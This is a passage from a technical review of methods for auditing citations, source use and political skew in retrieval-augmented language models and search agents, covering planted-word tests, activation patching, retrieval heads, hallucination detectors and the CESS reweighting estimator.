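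The researchers counted the rates of 79% to 90% differently. They planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. Without planted words, the rate is 100%, because they had picked only passages that the answer cited. Planting words therefore made the answer less likely to cite the passage, and the rates are high only because of how the researchers chose the passages.

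However, the control doesn't rule out a fault in the model. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that the planted words came from, planting raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the copied statement, so their 55% may not be the same kind of artefact, but this can't be checked without a control.

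The difference between 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen doesn't show that the larger model cites less faithfully, because Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement. It can add the planted document and keep the original, whereas Qwen had to drop the original to cite the planted one. The two studies also chose the planted words differently.

Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia articles. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in 34 on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's citations are unfaithful on another.

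The control is also harder to run on a commercial system whose answers vary. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) reran GPT-5.4 on identical inputs in *CITECHOICE*, whether it cited a given page changed 15% of the time. This variation is as large as the planting effect in Qwen, so an evaluator would need to repeat the runs with and without planted words many times.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

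Developers now train some search agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer matches a reference. An agent that gets better at finding the right passage might also get better at citing it. Khan and Bhuyan tested this with three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often planting words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation.

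| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent cited significantly more faithfully than the original model. The only significant difference was R-Search's higher rate of unfaithful citations on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the rewards do not depend on which passage the agent cites.

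The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, it would probably have detected a fall from 14% to 7%, but it could have missed a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 14% to 11%.

Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages, which kept the evidence equal but removed the task the agents were trained for. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so its rate there covers fewer and possibly easier questions. Without a model trained on the same data by another method, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

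### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation can have an innocent explanation. After planting, the passage does contain the words, and the prompt limits the model to answering from the passages, so citing the cartoon could be a clumsy way of following instructions. This explanation is weak for the fragment "Heath Ledger plays the", which leaves out the role, but the researchers did not check by hand how often the explanation applies.

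The first citation may be faithful even if the second is wrong, because the model could have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and mislabelled its source only in the second run. A citation that stays the same in both runs may also be unfaithful. A model that answers from memory and then looks for an article with matching words would often still cite the Ledger article, which shares more words with the answer than the four planted articles do. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

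The test shows that a citation can follow surface wording even when the real evidence is still in the model's context. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Do LLMs Cite?* by examining the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, where citation marks depend heavily on matching names. An auditor therefore can't treat a single citation as proof that the model used the cited page.

An evaluator can test whether an answer came from the passages by changing details in them, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. The share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% in the one with 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most answers followed the passages, but the presence of a citation did not distinguish them from answers that came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory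 carried a citation, about the same as for other answers. For instance, when the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5 7B gave the true year, 1977, and cited three of the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also compared their rates with those of Wallat and colleagues. Changing a date detects an answer that did not come from the passages, while planting detects a citation to a passage that offers no real support. A model that takes a finding from passage 3 but cites passage 5 fails only the planting test. Abbas and colleagues add that the highest rates for Command R+ come from conditions designed to provoke the fault, so those rates do not estimate how common the fault is in normal use.

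The increase with size suggests that larger models may answer from memory more often, but a 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Llama's higher rate at 8 billion also shows that size is not the only factor. The date-changing test requires only control over the passages and a copy of the answer, so an evaluator could run it on a current commercial model by supplying the documents.

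One automatic check is not yet good enough. Abbas and colleagues compared a model's confidence in the disputed date with and without the passages. This identified answers that came from memory better than the other types of method they tried, with an average score of 0.79, but at most 45% of the answers it flagged had come from memory. The check mostly detects what a model had already memorized, even if the model didn't use it in the answer.

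Removing documents tests their influence more directly than reading citations does. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives an example in which every citation passed its check, yet removing one cited document had little effect and removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably. The cutoff for a noticeable change is usually the median change for that answer, so about half the documents would meet it in almost any case. The example shows that cited and influential documents can differ, but not how often they do.

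All of these experiments used factual questions with known answers. In an answer to a disputed question, several documents may contribute to one sentence, and a conclusion such as "the benefits outweigh the costs" contains no date to change. The rates for such answers could be higher or lower.

### Using cited outlets in a bias audit

A list of citations is still direct evidence of what a system shows its users. If most of the links lead to one side's outlets, readers who click them will mostly see that side, regardless of which sources the model used to write the answer.

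*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of these citations, 9% led to news outlets. The paper scored each outlet from −1, if mainly registered Democrats shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if mainly registered Republicans did. The outlets cited by each company's models leaned left. But an outlet's audience is an imperfect guide to the political slant of a particular article, and users' questions also affected which outlets the models cited.

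Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary search results for the same queries and found that the AI Overviews linked to fewer left-leaning outlets and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This is compatible with Yang's finding of a left lean, because Yang compared citations with an even split, while Aral and colleagues compared them with ordinary search. If ordinary results had a balance of −0.5 and AI answers −0.3, the AI answers would lean left, but less than the search results. The studies also covered different products and rated outlets differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

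Neither study shows which pages the models read. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared citations with search logs for about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. GPT-4o's logs listed almost exactly the pages it cited, but 7% of its citations led to pages missing from the logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs. If so, even an auditor with access to the logs would see only part of what the model read.

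The number of citations a page receives can also depend on its layout. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages that a GPT-5.4 search agent had found, in which both pages seemed to support the same fact. A language model rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists. With the rest of the search unchanged, the structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer than the plain one, but the total number of citations did not rise. The share of answers that cited the page at all differed by 4.5 points, which could be chance. If one side's think tanks use more headings and lists, counting every citation could create an apparent political skew. Counting each page once per answer reduces this risk.

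Search rank can mislead an auditor in a similar way. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of its results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped two matched pages, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points in one test and not at all in another. Most of the gap is probably because the better pages appear first.

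A citation list is most useful alongside a complete record of what the model read. Suppose a system reads ten pages on the minimum wage, five from each side, and cites one from side 1 and four from side 2. The balance is 0 for the pages it read and −0.6 for the pages it cited, so the imbalance arose after retrieval. The generator may have relied mainly on side 2, or it may have used both sides but cited mostly side 2. An evaluator who controls the prompt can test this by changing a figure in the uncited side 1 pages and checking whether the answer changes.

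If the pages the model read also have a balance of −0.6, the imbalance was there before the model wrote anything. An outsider without a record of those pages can still use a one-sided list of citations to choose which questions to reword and rerun.

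## Examining how the model uses documents internally

Suppose study C reports that incomes rose after a minimum wage increase, and the model learned the same thing in training. The answer and its citation can look the same whether the model used C or its training. Editing C would show whether the model follows it, but only when C contradicts the model's training. Anyone who has the model's weights can instead run the original prompt and inspect or change the values the model computes while producing its answer.

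A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds to them. Each layer has attention heads, 32 in that model, which move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information mainly from those with high weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Information from a document can reach the answer only through attention, while researchers usually treat the feed-forward layers as the main store of parametric knowledge. After the last layer, the vector of the latest token determines the probabilities for the next one.

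### Changing one internal value at a time

Activation patching compares two runs on prompts that differ in one respect. For example, Study C could report in one prompt that incomes "rose" and in the other that they "fell". The researcher saves the internal values from the "rose" run, then runs the "fell" prompt with one value, such as the output of a single attention head, replaced by the saved one. If the model becomes more likely to write "rose", that value carried part of the difference between the documents. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls patching one of the foundational techniques of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output by how its parts work.

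Causal mediation analysis expresses the result as a share of the whole effect. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, use these definitions:

total effect = Y(X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

indirect effect = Y(X = 0, M from the run with X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

X is the version of the prompt, Y is the outcome and M is the patched value. In the example, let Y be the log-odds of "rose" against "fell", equal to 3 when C reports a rise (X = 1) and −1 when it reports a fall (X = 0). The total effect is then 4. If patching one head in the "fell" run moves Y from −1 to 0, the indirect effect through that head is 1, a quarter of the total.

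Attention knockout cuts a connection between two tokens instead of replacing a value. The researcher sets the weight that one token gives the other to zero and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. An evaluator could stop the answer from attending to C while leaving C in the prompt, which avoids the unusual prompts that removing a document creates. However, the question usually comes after the documents, so its tokens may already have absorbed information from C. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) addresses this by blocking attention from the tokens of a named entity to the retrieved text in the early layers, and varies how many layers the block covers.

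These methods have the same weakness as removing documents one at a time. Disabling one of two heads changes nothing if the other can supply the same fact, and restoring one does little if both are needed. Researchers therefore often patch in both directions, disabling a part to test whether it is necessary and restoring it to test whether it is sufficient.

### Heads that copy from the context

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that fetch information from a long prompt. They hid a sentence in unrelated text, asked the model about it, and counted how often each head gave its highest weight to the token the model was about to write. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, meaning they copied more than a tenth of the hidden sentence's tokens on average. They called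 these retrieval heads.

Masking these heads changed what the models wrote. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them masked it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking random other heads had little effect. For Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, but hardly affected the score on exam questions it answered directly from what it had learned. This is fairly direct evidence that reading from a document and recalling learned information depend on partly different components.

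The set of heads in use changes as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, repeated the test token by token, using random strings as the hidden text so that no model could have memorized them. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. Across five models, the average overlap between the active heads and the 20 heads that scored highest overall ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, where 1 means identical sets.

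The low overlap partly reflects the sizes of the sets. Even if all 13 active heads were on the list of 20, the overlap would be only 0.65. Llama's average of 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 are on the list, and the same calculation gives roughly two thirds for the other models. A fixed list therefore contains most of the active heads at a typical step. Wu and colleagues had also noticed that the weaker heads activate only for certain words. The heads missing from the list still matter, because masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking an equal number from the fixed list.

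Lin and colleagues then used five heads at a time to find the useful passages for questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. Choosing the heads again at each step, instead of keeping them fixed, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.51 to 0.56 but lowered the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's from 0.54 to 0.50.

Retrieval heads could show which study supplied a figure in a skewed answer. If the model writes "6%" while its active retrieval heads attend to study C, C is the likely source, and a knockout could confirm it. The method works less well for slanted wording, since a phrase such as "critics fear" may not appear in any document. For HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues used a looser measure, the share of a head's attention that falls on the relevant passages, but attending to a passage does not prove that the model used it.

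### Reading a document or recalling a fact

Two research groups used mediation analysis in 2024 to compare how much an answer depends on the model's memory and on the supplied document. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) on factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", using GPT-4 to write a context containing the answer. They added noise to the prompt, restored the feed-forward output at the end of the subject's name, where models tend to recall facts about it, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For Llama 2, the average effect over 50 prompts was 0.2 without a document and 0.0375 with one. When a document was present, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name reduced the answer's probability by less than 5%.

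The researchers concluded that the models rely minimally on parametric knowledge once they have a document. That is stronger than the evidence allows, because the two conditions differed in more than the document's presence. The researchers damaged only the subject's name when there was no document, but damaged the whole context as well when there was one, so restoring one small part might recover less for that reason alone. The size of the drop is also uncertain. *From RAGs to rich parameters* reports a drop of about fivefold for Llama 2, whereas a shorter paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reports about tenfold for Llama 2 and 35-fold for Phi-2.

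Farahani and Johansson set the two sources against each other. They studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its retriever, on about 1,250 questions that it could answer both with and without a document. They then replaced the answer in the document with a false one and measured how far the model's preference moved towards it. ATLAS mostly copied from the document. Some of its answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" show what it responded to:

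| What the context sentence stated about Milan | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It was made Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| It was made Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| It has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| It has been well known since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |

The third sentence names Sweden without saying what its capital is, but the model copied "Milan" from it more confidently than from the first. Across the full set of questions, patching pointed to two steps. In the early layers, the words for the subject and the relation (here "Sweden" and "capital") influenced whether the model treated the document as relevant. In later layers, the effect shifted to the words the model could copy as its answer.

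In ATLAS, feed-forward layers contributed more to the copying than attention did. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers convert the copied words into a form that the answer-writing part of the model can use. Unlike the other models in this section, ATLAS has separate parts for reading and writing, so the result may not apply to them. It does show that feed-forward activity is not always recall.

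Later work has narrowed the conclusion that context overrides a model's memory. The 2026 paper *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* partly supports it, finding that four of five models followed a single document in at least 94% of cases, however certain the document sounded. But it also describes a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. A model that relies less on memory has therefore not necessarily used the document. This may partly explain why adding any document can shift a model's political answers.

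A model's memory also still interferes when the model is supposed to follow the document. In *Task Matters* (2025), models performed worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned, except in tasks that required no knowledge. They also relied more on memory when the passage was implausible. How much a model relies on the document rather than its memory therefore depends on the task and the text, so a result from questions about capitals may not apply to a summary of research on wages.

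Individual heads are also less specialized than they first seemed. Experiments in 2023 identified some heads that promote the answer in the context and others that promote the memorized one. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the 2025 research behind the ParaConflict benchmark found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of changing several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. In models that take images as well as text, however, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a small set of heads in the upper layers that settles conflicts between a picture and what the model has learned. Attention favoured the picture, while feed-forward layers favoured prior knowledge. The broad division between reading and recall thus has support from several kinds of model, but a list of "context heads" made with one set of questions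 may be wrong for another.

### Detectors that compare the two signals

Patching takes many runs per question. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates one score for reading and another for recall during a single run, and uses them to detect statements that the retrieved documents contradict or do not support.

Their external context score finds the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their vectors are to that of the token the model is writing. Their parametric knowledge score converts a token's vector into next-word probabilities before and after a feed-forward layer and measures how far the probabilities move. The detector combines the two:

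H = sum of α × (knowledge scores) − sum of β × (context scores)

The sums cover the layers and heads that best separate supported from unsupported answers, and α and β are positive weights. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores for supported answers, while the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores for unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels, ReDeEP scored 0.73 to 0.82 for three Llama models. Guessing would score 0.5.

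Much of that performance may come from recognizing the type of task. RAGTruth combines question answering, news summaries and texts written from structured data. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of the texts written from data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags every text written from data and nothing else. The rule scored 0.71, while the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64 on that model. On another dataset, with Llama 3 8B and settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50.

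A detector of political skew could fail in the same way. If most of the skewed answers in its training data concern immigration and most of the balanced ones concern trade, it could learn to recognize the topic of immigration rather than skew. An evaluator should therefore compare the detector with a rule based only on topic, and test it on topics that were not in the training data.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) points out that ReDeEP linked its scores to unsupported statements but did not check whether the scores measure reading and recall. LUMINA measures reading by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and recording how much the next-word probabilities change. It measures recall by how many layers the model goes through before settling on its next word. The table shows results on HalluRAG, which contains only question answering, so differences in task type cannot explain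 them. LN-entropy is a simple measure of how uncertain the model is about its words.

| Generator | ReDeEP | LN-entropy | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

LUMINA had the highest score for all three generators, but for Llama 2 7B simple uncertainty scored almost as high. A high score therefore may not be due to separating reading from recall. On RAGTruth, LUMINA led ReDeEP by much less, and with Llama 3 8B it scored slightly lower.

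Yeh and colleagues also tested whether their scores measure what they are supposed to. For example, the reading score should be higher when the prompt contains documents, and the recall score should be higher when it does not. The scores passed all four tests in all four models. However, the tests compare averages over more than 65,000 tokens, where even small differences are statistically significant, so a score could pass them and still be wrong for many individual sentences. A stricter check would use answers whose source is known, such as those that Abbas and colleagues obtained by changing dates in the passages.

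Other successors to ReDeEP include *SEReDeEP* (2025), which adds a measure of uncertainty about meaning, and *InterpDetect* (2025), which also builds on the two original scores. *FACTUM* (2026) is the most informative for interpreting the recall signal. In it, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues looked for citations that do not support their claims. They measured the size of the update that the feed-forward layers make when the model writes a citation number, and found larger updates for correct citations than for incorrect ones in both Llama models they tested. If large updates meant that the model was ignoring its documents, correct citations would be expected to have smaller updates.

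Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model is confirming the document's claim with its own knowledge. The feed-forward layers may instead be processing what the model has just read, which would fit the ATLAS results. The comparison with ReDeEP is loose because the two studies measured feed-forward activity differently and looked for different errors. In either case, a strong feed-forward signal in an answer's liberal sentences would not show that the model already held that view.

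FACTUM's four scores reached 0.737 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.536 for ReDeEP's two scores in the same type of classifier. FACTUM's precision was 0.334, so about two of every three citations it flagged as incorrect were actually correct. The data for that model included only 107 incorrect citations, which another language model had labelled. The detector tests whether a citation is correct, not whether it is faithful.

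### How Llama 3.1 8B decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used patching to study a model's decision to cite. They ran each question twice with the same instructions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one that had the same sentence structure. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The instructions told the model to cite the document only when using information from it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

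After the answer, the model can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs each patch recovered:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

This measure is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. The analysis covers only questions that share one sentence structure and for which the two runs showed clear, opposite preferences. This restriction makes the patterns easier to see but may exclude less typical cases.

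In the first layer, the feed-forward component changed the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed information from that vector to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text was identical in both runs, yet patching the vector for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name in the question as one that also appears in the document.

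Heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, roughly layers 10 to 20, then built on this signal. Corrupting a single head, number 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. This does not mean that 60% of the citations disappeared. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, losing 60% of that 6-point difference lowers the preference from 4 to 0.4, and the model still cites. Restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the preference, so none was sufficient alone. Van Dort and Heuss compare the mechanism to a series of conditions that must all hold, which makes a citation easier to prevent than to produce.

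They had expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's internal representation of the answer, here "Kampala", but that representation was not among the most decisive influences. They infer that the model may decide to cite through a process that runs alongside the one that writes the answer, which would explain how an answer from memory can carry a citation. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap.

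The irrelevant documents contained neither the name in the question nor the answer, so a model could tell them from the relevant ones by the name alone. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the name is enough. The ATLAS example about Milan and Sweden suggests that it sometimes might be. If so, a model could cite a wage study because it names the city in the question and leave out an equally useful study that doesn't.

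Van Dort and Heuss next tried to steer the model by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. The results varied widely:

- Multiplying the outputs of components that favour citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the outputs of components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 87%.
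- On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.001 to 0.024.

The last result is a more than twentyfold improvement, but almost 98% of answers still failed the strict test. Some failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed citation. Across the full set of single-document questions, strengthening the components also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents. This suggests that the intervention mainly made the model more likely to cite and did little to help it identify which documents it had used.

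### Applying these methods to a skew

Internal evidence is most useful when the documents and the model lean in the same direction. Suppose a model with a liberal lean reads a liberal document about the minimum wage and gives a liberal answer. Removing the document may not change the answer, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training. An evaluator could add noise to the vectors for both the document and the question's topic words, then restore one of them at a time. If the lean returns when the document is restored, reading the document was enough to produce it. If it returns when the topic words are restored, the model's recall from training was enough. Both can be true of the same answer. The noise should cover the same text in every run, to avoid the problem in Wadhwa and colleagues' comparison.

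The outcome measure must record which side the answer favours. The probabilities of the two answer letters in Kim and colleagues' political test would be suitable. Mediation analysis can be applied to social bias as well as facts. Farahani and Johansson credit its first use on language models to Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias in 2020, though not in answers based on retrieved documents. The retrieval experiments above measured factual recall, unsupported statements and citations, so they do not show which components carry political or social bias.

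These methods would be difficult to extend to a skew. Most of the experiments examined one short answer with one correct word, whereas a report on the minimum wage has hundreds of words and may favor one side through what it omits. Patching can explain why the model wrote "rose" instead of "fell", but there is no single token at which a model leaves out a study of job losses. A skew is also an average over many questions, and heads that change roles between questions may not have a stable average effect. An evaluator would need to identify the relevant components on one set of questions and test them on another.

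Most of the models had between about 3 and 13 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. An outsider cannot patch a commercial model, because patching requires its weights. They can run the same documents through an open model to get ideas for what to test, such as whether repeated names attract citations. But the commercial system may weigh the documents differently, so they would then have to check those ideas on it by editing the documents or the question, if the system allows it.

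## Finding the stage at fault when an agent runs its own searches

An ordinary RAG system retrieves its documents once, so an evaluator can swap them and ask the same question again. A search agent uses what it has already read to write its next query, choose which page to open and decide when to stop, so a bias in the first few results can grow.

Suppose an agent researching the minimum wage first opens a study of restaurant layoffs. It then searches for "restaurant closures after minimum wage increase", opens two more reports of job losses, and stops searching because it concludes that the evidence is consistent. Its report cites all three documents correctly, but the agent never searched for effects on incomes, which would have turned up studies on the other side. This kind of loop could explain some of the one-sided reports in the DeepTRACE audit.

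### How an early lean can grow

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly searches diverge in Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. They started pairs of runs from the same saved state and first query, and changed only whether the search tool ranked supporting or opposing documents higher. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 63.9% of the pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75.0%.

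An agent's searches can also differ between runs even when nothing outside the agent has changed. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each question five times and measured how much the queries overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets. On BrowseComp, whose questions require an agent to combine scattered clues from the web, the average overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of questions where the next step is usually clearer, the overlap was still above 0.54 in the third round.

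Diverging runs produce a skew only if whatever comes first pulls the agent the same way across many runs. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented the people and events in the questions so that the models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one unrelated document. Putting the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models choose that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the result for the tenth unclear.

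When the researchers instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt, their order had a detectable effect on only one model. Searching therefore seems to make agents more sensitive to order, but the two conditions differed in other ways. In the researchers' example, the prompt had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so a model could follow the majority. The searching agent saw one of each on its first page of results and could make only three tool calls, including the search.

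An agent's earlier searches can also keep it from finding a better approach. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten searches that led nowhere, or a history of the same length about unrelated documents, and checked whether the agents then found a more useful line of search. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of runs after the unrelated history but in only 23.5% after the failed searches. For seven other models the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and another showed none. The results did not detectably change when the prompt described the earlier work as another assistant's instead of the agent's own.

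### Comparing what the agent read with what it could have read

Xiao and colleagues measure the lean that builds up during a search by comparing two averages of the documents' evidence scores. The pool average, their reference point, covers every document in the candidate pool. The Opened Mean covers only the documents the agent opened, so it is the agent's retrieval skew, E.

A gap in a single run may be due to chance, because agents often open only a few documents. If an agent picks two documents at random from a large pool that is evenly split between the sides, both will support the same side half the time. The Opened Mean will then differ from the pool average by 0.5 on average, even though the agent chose without bias. An evaluator therefore needs to average the signed gaps over many questions and runs.

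An evaluator who has labelled every document in the pool can calculate the pool average directly, but labelling thousands of documents may be impractical. Xiao and colleagues therefore developed an estimator, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), that needs true scores only for the documents the agent opened.

### Reweighting the documents by their chance of selection

CESS gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open, as a pollster gives more weight to people who rarely answer surveys. Suppose a pool has two documents for side 1, each scored +1, and two for side 2, each scored −1, so its average is 0. The search tool ranks side 1 higher, and the agent opens one document. It has a 40% chance of opening each side 1 document and a 10% chance for each side 2 document. Over many runs, the documents it reads average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

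To correct this, the evaluator divides each document's score by the product of the number of documents in the pool and the chance of opening that document. A side 1 document counts as 1 ÷ (4 × 0.4) = 0.625, and a side 2 document as −1 ÷ (4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The average over many runs is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the pool's average.

The correction is right on average, but each single result is far from 0, and −2.5 is not even on the scale. To reduce this variation, CESS starts with a prediction of every document's score and reweights only the prediction errors:

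estimate = average prediction for the pool + (1 ÷ K) × Σ [ (true score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s) ]

The sum runs over the rounds of the search, with one document per round. K is the maximum number of rounds, and N is the number of documents in the pool. For each round, p is the agent's chance of choosing that round's document, and s is its chance of reaching that round. If half of all runs stop before the second round, s is 0.5 for that round, and a prediction error there counts double.

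Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the pool average in expectation, even if the predictions are poor. The proof requires that the logged chances are correct and that the agent could have chosen any document and reached any round. In practice, they also move the result part of the way back towards the prediction and keep it between −1 and 1. This makes the result more stable, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

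If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, CESS reports an interval instead of a single number. The interval covers every case from all the unreachable documents supporting side 1 to all of them supporting side 2. On a scale that is 2 wide, the interval is 0.2 wide if a tenth of the pool is out of reach. In a simulation where the agent always made the same choice in the same situation, it could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The intervals contained the true pool average in all 16,000 cases, but they must have been about 1.9 wide, so they gave almost no information about the lean.

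### Results on a public agent

To test CESS on Open Deep Research, the researchers kept the agent's planning, queries and report writing, but replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed pool of documents and logged the chance of selecting each one. They used 36 debatable claims, ranked the documents in two orders and ran each combination three times, for 216 runs. The table shows the results after the agent had selected two documents. Error is the estimate's average distance from the true pool average. Order sensitivity is how much the estimate changes between the two rankings.

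| Estimate | Error | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 0 |
| Reweighted, without moving back towards the prediction | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced the error by 60.1% and the order sensitivity by 87.2%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the predictions, which reduced the error by 58% without any information from the search. An error of 0.57 is also close to what chance alone would produce with two documents per run. The order sensitivity is better evidence that the ranking mattered, because both runs in each pair used the same random draws.

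The opened documents were more useful on MS2, a set of questions from medical reviews, where the agent made four selections from a pool of about 16 documents. The error was 0.257 for the prediction alone, 0.174 for the Opened Mean and 0.158 for CESS, 9.2% lower than the Opened Mean. Order sensitivity fell by 39.4%.

A simpler method was more accurate than CESS in searches of up to ten rounds on the debatable claims. It moved the Opened Mean three quarters of the way towards the average pool balance of other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. CESS was less sensitive to order, at 0.161 compared with 0.239 for the simpler method. An evaluator should therefore compare any correction like CESS with simple alternatives on questions where the whole pool has labels.

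### Why a corrected estimate cannot show what the search caused

Suppose the pool averages 0.1. The documents the agent reads average 0.5 when the search tool ranks supporting documents first and −0.2 when it ranks opposing documents first, so the change in ranking shifts the average by 0.7. A perfect correction would bring both averages to 0.1, reducing the difference to 0.

Xiao and colleagues prove in general that if an estimator's expected value equals the pool average however the agent searches, then the expected difference between its results for any two ways of searching is zero. An evaluator can use such an estimator to learn what the pool supports, but not how a change in the search affected what the agent read. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to run the agent both ways and compare the uncorrected averages.

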